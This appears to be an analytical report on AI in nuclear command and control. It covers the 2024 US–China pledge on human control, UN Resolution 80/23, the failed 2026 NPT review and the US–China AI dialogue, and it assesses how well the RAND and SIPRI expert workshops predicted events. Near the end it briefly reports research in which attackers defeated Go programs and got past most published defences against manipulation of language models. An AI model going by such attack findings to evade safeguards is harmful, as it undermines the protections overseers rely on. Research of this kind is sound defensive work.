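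Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the United States met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

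The two governments did not sign a treaty or set up a way to check that each keeps the promise. The promise still has some value, because either country would find it harder to defend automating a launch after publicly rejecting the idea. They also give up little by promising this if neither wants to automate a launch.

### The United Nations resolution

Mexico took the subject to the First Committee in 2025, and the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on 1 December. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies guaranteeing that such systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the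 resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks.

Boulanin and colleagues had recommended the First Committee as the forum five years earlier. But the resolution does not mention SIPRI or RAND, and Mexico had good reasons of its own to choose the committee.

The resolution received 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. The resolution quoted the United Kingdom and France's own promise, but their opposition does not necessarily contradict that promise. The text also asks states to publish doctrines and report on them, and treats human control as a temporary measure until they eliminate nuclear weapons.

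At the same session, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States opposed that one too, objecting that it was a step towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Many states that would not support human control of nuclear command systems were willing to support further talks on military AI in general. Some supporters of the nuclear resolution wanted it to be stronger. Egypt voted for it but regretted that negotiators had removed much of its ambition on disarmament and risk reduction, according to a United Nations transcript.

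The resolution is not binding, despite the word "demands". Boulanin and colleagues note that such resolutions can still help establish norms, but a norm about nuclear command will be weak as long as nuclear-armed states do not support it. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also attributes the resolution's limited reach to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

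The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. On 19 October that year, India told the disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It also said it was prepared to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Such an arrangement could be binding, but India would need other nuclear-armed states to join it.

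### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

For a few weeks in 2026, it looked as if NPT members might endorse human control. On 6 May, the president of their review conference, Do Hung Viet, circulated a draft calling for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), and several wanted the text to cover decisions on nuclear use explicitly. Several also thought the draft did too little about AI in command systems.

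*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among the supporters of some version of the wording. Russia called it unnecessary. InDepthNews reported that Russia had been alone in opposing language on AI in nuclear command. In *One Day To Go*, Hassan Elbahtimy (2026) compared the drafts and found that by 21 May a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies had replaced the wording.

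The conference ended the next day without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) write in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that an important reason was a sentence about Iran, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused to accept. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Viet never put the final draft forward for adoption. The words on human control had already been removed from the draft, so a compromise on Iran would not have restored them.

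Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to leave the question of human responsibility unsettled so they can use it in bargaining. Flatoff and Kimball offer some support for this. They report that the five nuclear powers in the treaty worked together to remove specific commitments on reducing their weapons and their reliance on them. But the conference worked by consensus, so one state could have kept out the wording on human responsibility by itself. The other four powers had already promised some form of human control and had less reason to fear that wording. An agreed text would not have covered India, Pakistan or Israel, which have never joined the treaty.

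### The American and Chinese dialogue

In September 2026 China and the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one refers to the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one refers to an AI dialogue. In both, the sentences that establish the dialogue and the channel do not mention nuclear weapons or require either country to report any particular incident.

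American experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to deal mainly with AI agents that break into computer systems, or with accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

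Such a call could help if an AI agent accidentally disrupted a warning satellite, because the satellite's owner might otherwise suspect the start of an attack. It would work only if the other government admitted the failure within minutes and the owner believed the explanation. The channel also leaves out Russia, which took part in the most worrying incidents that SIPRI's participants imagined. Russia and the United States have had no binding limits on their strategic arsenals since New START expired in February 2026.

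In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing testing methods would resemble SIPRI's proposal for joint work on AI safety, but Bessent did not say the two countries had agreed to do so.

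### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Geist and Lohn worried that a promise of human control can leave AI's role in warning and advice unsettled, as did Chernavskikh and Palayer. Suppose one program detects missiles, another estimates the likelihood of an attack, and a third recommends a response. A president who then makes the final decision has kept the promise, even though all the information behind that decision came from programs.

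The official texts differ in how far they address this problem.

| Text | What people should control | Does it cover warning and advice? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French policies | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Yes, if the action is "critical" | National policy |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political statement |
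| UN Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, in general terms | Not binding |
| Early NPT drafts, 2026 | Nuclear weapons, at all times | Unclear | None, as the conference adopted nothing |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Not specified | No | Political announcement |
| India's statement, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | National position |

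The American, British and French wording is the most useful of the national promises because it covers the information that reaches a leader. But none of the three governments defines "critical" in these promises. A program that filters out faint radar signals before an officer sees them determines what evidence the officer has for questioning an alarm, yet it might seem routine.

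## How much weight can the workshops' judgments bear?

The workshops are better evidence of how AI could contribute to nuclear war than of how likely it is to do so. Neither institute published participants' individual probability estimates or a rule for deciding when the group had reached a consensus. Of the experts' expectations that are now old enough to check, those about AI itself have proved more accurate than those about how soon armed forces would use it.

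### Open discussion and the Delphi method

Structured elicitation collects and combines expert judgments by fixed rules. In the Delphi method, its best-known form, each expert first makes a private estimate. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their answers, often several times. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague, and the organisers have a record of how far opinion moved.

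RAND researchers invented the Delphi method in the 1950s and tried it on a nuclear question. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to reduce American munitions production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the final answers were right, and some experts may have moved towards the middle simply because the summaries showed them where it was.

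The RAND and SIPRI workshops relied on presentations, group discussion and written summaries. Discussion is a good way to explain AI to a missile specialist, or deterrence to a programmer, but a summary of it can hide large differences of opinion. One participant might put the chance that AI will seriously damage nuclear stability by 2040 at 2 per cent, and another at 60 per cent. Both can accept that AI "could" do so, yet they would probably disagree about any expensive measure to prevent it.

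The wording of RAND's main finding also varies. Geist and Lohn first write that participants "appeared to agree" that advanced AI could severely compromise stability. In their conclusions, they write that participants "agreed" that it had significant potential to upset the foundations of stability. They also write that participants at the Santa Monica meeting seemed to think advanced AI would "likely" be destabilising in a future standoff. "Likely" is a much stronger claim than "could", and without a vote or a set of estimates, readers cannot tell which was closer to the general view.

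In SIPRI's first volume, Boulanin uses similar phrases, such as "broadly agree", "most contributors" and "some authors". He reports unanimity on the need for an international discussion of military AI, which is unsurprising because the participants had just attended one. But his contributors signed their essays, so a reader who doubts his summary can go through the chapters and count how many support each view.

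### Who took part

Many of the participants at RAND's first meeting worked for RAND, and the AI engineers in the series were unusually interested in AI safety. Geist and Lohn acknowledge the problem with the engineers but do not explain how they chose the invitees. People who work together or share a concern tend to make the same mistakes, so their combined judgment is less informative than the size of the group suggests.

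A standard formula shows roughly how much less. If *n* experts estimate the same quantity and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent estimates. The correlations below are invented, since nobody measured them at the workshops.

| Experts | Correlation between their errors | Equivalent number of independent experts |
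|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Tripling the size of a like-minded group therefore adds almost nothing, while inviting people who think differently can more than double its value. This favours SIPRI's design because, according to Boulanin and colleagues, the project's participants and authors came from 18 countries and Taiwan, whereas RAND held all its meetings in the United States and intended them largely for Americans.

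A varied group can still lack the knowledge to judge a particular question. Most of the Arlington group may not have known the technical details of machine-made fakes, for example, so the group's failure to agree about the fakes is not evidence that the argument was weak. The same caution applies when nuclear specialists predict what software will be able to do, or when programmers predict how a general will react to it. A formal procedure would not have supplied the missing knowledge, but the organizers could have used one to ask participants how well they knew each subject and to report the specialists' answers separately.

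SIPRI's essays have their own selection problem, because they came only from participants who agreed to write. The volumes therefore reflect those participants' views better than the views of everyone who attended, and may make expert opinion look more uniform than it was. Boulanin and colleagues found what seemed to be general agreement among nuclear-weapon experts that machine learning should stay out of nuclear command and control. They mention a notable exception in two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. Their article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* called for an automated system based on machine learning, and appeared in August 2019, after SIPRI's workshops had ended. Two dissenters do not disprove a general agreement, but participants might have discussed a ban more rigorously if someone had argued for automation in person.

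### Looking for mechanisms instead of odds

Much of this criticism would matter less if the aim was to find ways AI could cause trouble, rather than to estimate their likelihood. One person can discover a danger that everyone else has missed. The participant who imagined a lost underwater sensor setting off a nuclear alert near Murmansk did not need the others to agree, because anyone can follow the chain of events and look for a step that would fail. Averaging the group's opinions might have hidden that scenario.

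SIPRI's stated aims of raising awareness and comparing regional views did not require probability estimates. The preface to its first volume describes the project as a first attempt at a nuanced analysis, and Boulanin and colleagues wrote a year later that any assessment of AI's effect on nuclear weapons could only be speculative. Experts who have barely begun to discuss a subject may not know which questions to put in a survey. If RAND's organisers had sent out a questionnaire on false alarms, for example, they would have missed that the Chinese experts were more afraid of failing to detect a real attack.

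Saalman's volume brought that fear to English-speaking readers, along with the Chinese worry about having to absorb several attacks before retaliating. The literature is mostly Western, so a few signed essays from the region are more useful than a precise average of Western opinion to readers who want to know how a policy might look from Beijing or Islamabad.

Signed essays also let readers trace a view to its evidence. Readers can look up the University of Missouri experiment that Li Xiang cited, for example, and see that it did not involve moving launchers. They can't check an unnamed RAND participant's opinion this way, or RAND's unpublished model of how many warheads it takes to destroy a launcher.

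This defence has limits, because both institutes judged likelihoods as well as listing mechanisms. Geist and Lohn called continuous progress in AI arguably the most plausible reading of recent trends. Boulanin and colleagues expected nuclear-armed states to adopt AI slowly, and found it "hard to imagine" AI alone being the decisive trigger for nuclear use. Readers can reasonably ask how confident the authors were in these judgments and what they based them on. The purpose of the exercise was to imagine what others had overlooked, so difficulty in imagining an outcome is weak evidence against it.

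### Asking nuclear experts for probabilities

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). It asked them for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The institute also asked how much particular policies would change the risk.

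These answers are much easier to use than "significant potential". A government can compare a 5 per cent risk with other risks, and the gap between the two groups is clear. In a discussion, both groups might well have agreed that the risk was low but serious.

But precision did not settle the disagreement, and events may not either. If no such catastrophe happens by 2045, someone who first thought the two figures equally likely to be right should be only about 51 per cent confident in the lower one, because both forecasts gave a high probability of no catastrophe. The superforecasters' records come mostly from questions resolved within a few months or years, so their skill may not carry over to rare events decades away. The nuclear experts know the subject better, but they may overrate a danger they have spent their careers on.

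The headline figures also give no estimate of how much of the risk comes from AI or by what route, which was the workshops' main subject. A better design would first use open workshops to identify the routes, then ask the participants to estimate privately the chance of each step. For the fear of a disarming strike, they might estimate the chances that a state will field a system for tracking mobile missiles by 2040, that its rival will believe the system works, and that the rival will respond by putting its missiles on higher alert. The organisers would then learn whether people disagreed about the software or about how the government would behave, a distinction that RAND's three camps tend to blur.

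### How have the predictions fared?

Geist and Lohn favoured continued progress over the plateau that a few participants expected. They thought that heavy investment by companies and by governments such as China's would keep research going, and that expectations of progress could be partly self-fulfilling, as they had been with computer chips. So far they have been right. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that models can complete half the time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 it was at least 16 hours for the best model METR had measured, about the longest it could reliably measure with its tasks. This growth is hard to reconcile with a general plateau, though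 progress in software doesn't prove progress in finding submarines. The selection bias that Geist and Lohn admitted may have helped here, if engineers who worried about AI safety also expected AI to improve quickly.

They also thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI might play "aspects or stages" of military wargames better than any human. They saw the computer game StarCraft as a step on the way, and AI mastered it sooner than the 2040 date might suggest. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reported a DeepMind program that ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. In August 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced American fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, though the program always knew exactly where its opponent was. Someone who counts a dogfight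 as an aspect of a military exercise could say that the prediction has already come true. It remains undecided for the strategic decisions that made Geist and Lohn worry about AI advisers, and Payne's tournament of language models cannot settle it because it had no human players.

The expectation that AI would remain easy to deceive has held up well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into blunders that a good human player would avoid. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained attacking programs defeated all three. These results raise doubts about RAND's trusted adviser, which Geist and Lohn pictured as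 a descendant of a Go program.

Language models have the same problem. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attempts to manipulate such models and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. However, attackers in these experiments could practise against their targets, while an enemy of a nuclear-armed state usually could not.

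Predictions about military use have been less accurate. Some experts expected military use of the new AI to be many years, if not decades, away. This was already doubtful for armed forces in general, because the American military was using machine learning to sort drone video when SIPRI's workshops began. By June 2025, SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* described the integration of AI into military systems as increasing, and the American military opened its own platform for language models that December. The prediction could still be right about particular uses, such as drones that hunt submarines across an ocean.

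In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues predicted that the adoption of AI in nuclear forces would be "slow and steady", as is usual with military technology. Five years later, SIPRI wrote of the "rapid integration" of AI into nuclear and nuclear-related weapon systems. A change of definition does not easily explain the difference, because the 2020 report already counted early warning, surveillance and command systems as part of nuclear weapon systems. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* also describes AI as increasingly integrated into nuclear command systems. Chernavskikh's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), however, points to technological and logistical obstacles that could limit or slow adoption.

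Both descriptions may be accurate for different parts of a state's nuclear forces. A state could quickly add AI to the software that sorts its satellite pictures while leaving the equipment that transmits launch orders almost unchanged. Governments reveal too little about their nuclear systems for outsiders to measure how quickly they are adopting AI, so outsiders can't tell whether the prediction is right, though SIPRI's own change of language counts against it.

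| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep progressing instead of reaching a plateau | METR found rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can complete | Borne out so far |
| AI may play parts of military wargames at a superhuman level by 2040 | Early success in StarCraft and simulated dogfights, but no clear test of strategic decisions | Undecided |
| AI will remain vulnerable to deception for a long time | Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the 12 defences they tested | Borne out so far |
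| Military use is many years, if not decades, away | SIPRI reported increasing use in 2025 | Contradicted for armed forces in general |
| Nuclear forces will adopt AI slowly | SIPRI and Sethi describe growing use; Chernavskikh lists obstacles | Undecided |

Five claims are too few for a meaningful success rate, and the two that have held up best describe trends that were already visible in 2017. Those two still deserve some credit, because a reasonable person in 2017 could have expected the trends to level off. Boulanin and colleagues point out that every earlier boom in AI had ended in disappointment.

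### Claims that nobody can test

Many of the workshops' most important statements are too vague to score. Almost no outcome could disprove RAND's central finding, that AI had significant potential to upset nuclear stability by 2040. Even if the next 14 years are calm, the potential may have gone unrealised. SIPRI's conclusion that AI could be stabilising or destabilising, depending on the country and the region, is just as hard to disprove. Boulanin and colleagues also wrote that the question was when, how and by whom recent advances in AI would be adopted for nuclear forces, and no longer whether they would be. That claim cannot turn out to be wrong because it has no date.

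Their dismissal of general AI as science fiction "for the foreseeable future" has no end date either, and their distinction between narrow and general AI has since become harder to apply. Language models fit neither category well. A single model can now translate a speech, write a program and play a national leader in a simulated crisis, though often unreliably, and its developers didn't build it specifically for any of these tasks.

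The idea that danger peaks just after AI makes something new possible is clearer, but testing it would require secret information. Researchers would need to know when a state began using a new warning or tracking system and how many serious errors occurred each year afterward. States usually reveal such errors decades later, if at all.

Another problem with predictions about fear is that publishing them can help make them come true. Boulanin and colleagues warn that talk of an "AI arms race" can become a self-fulfilling prophecy by leading governments to treat AI as a matter of national security. Similarly, if Chinese planners keep reading that AI will soon expose their missile launchers, they may put the missiles on higher alert even if the software never works. An observer in 2040 could then judge the prediction correct without learning whether the experts had understood the technology.

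Some of the vague claims could have been made precise. Instead of saying that AI might lead states to raise their alert levels, the organisers could have asked participants for the probability that, by 2030, a nuclear-armed state would publicly raise its alert level and name a rival's AI as a reason. That question has a clear answer, but it would miss a state that raised its alert level in secret or gave a different reason.
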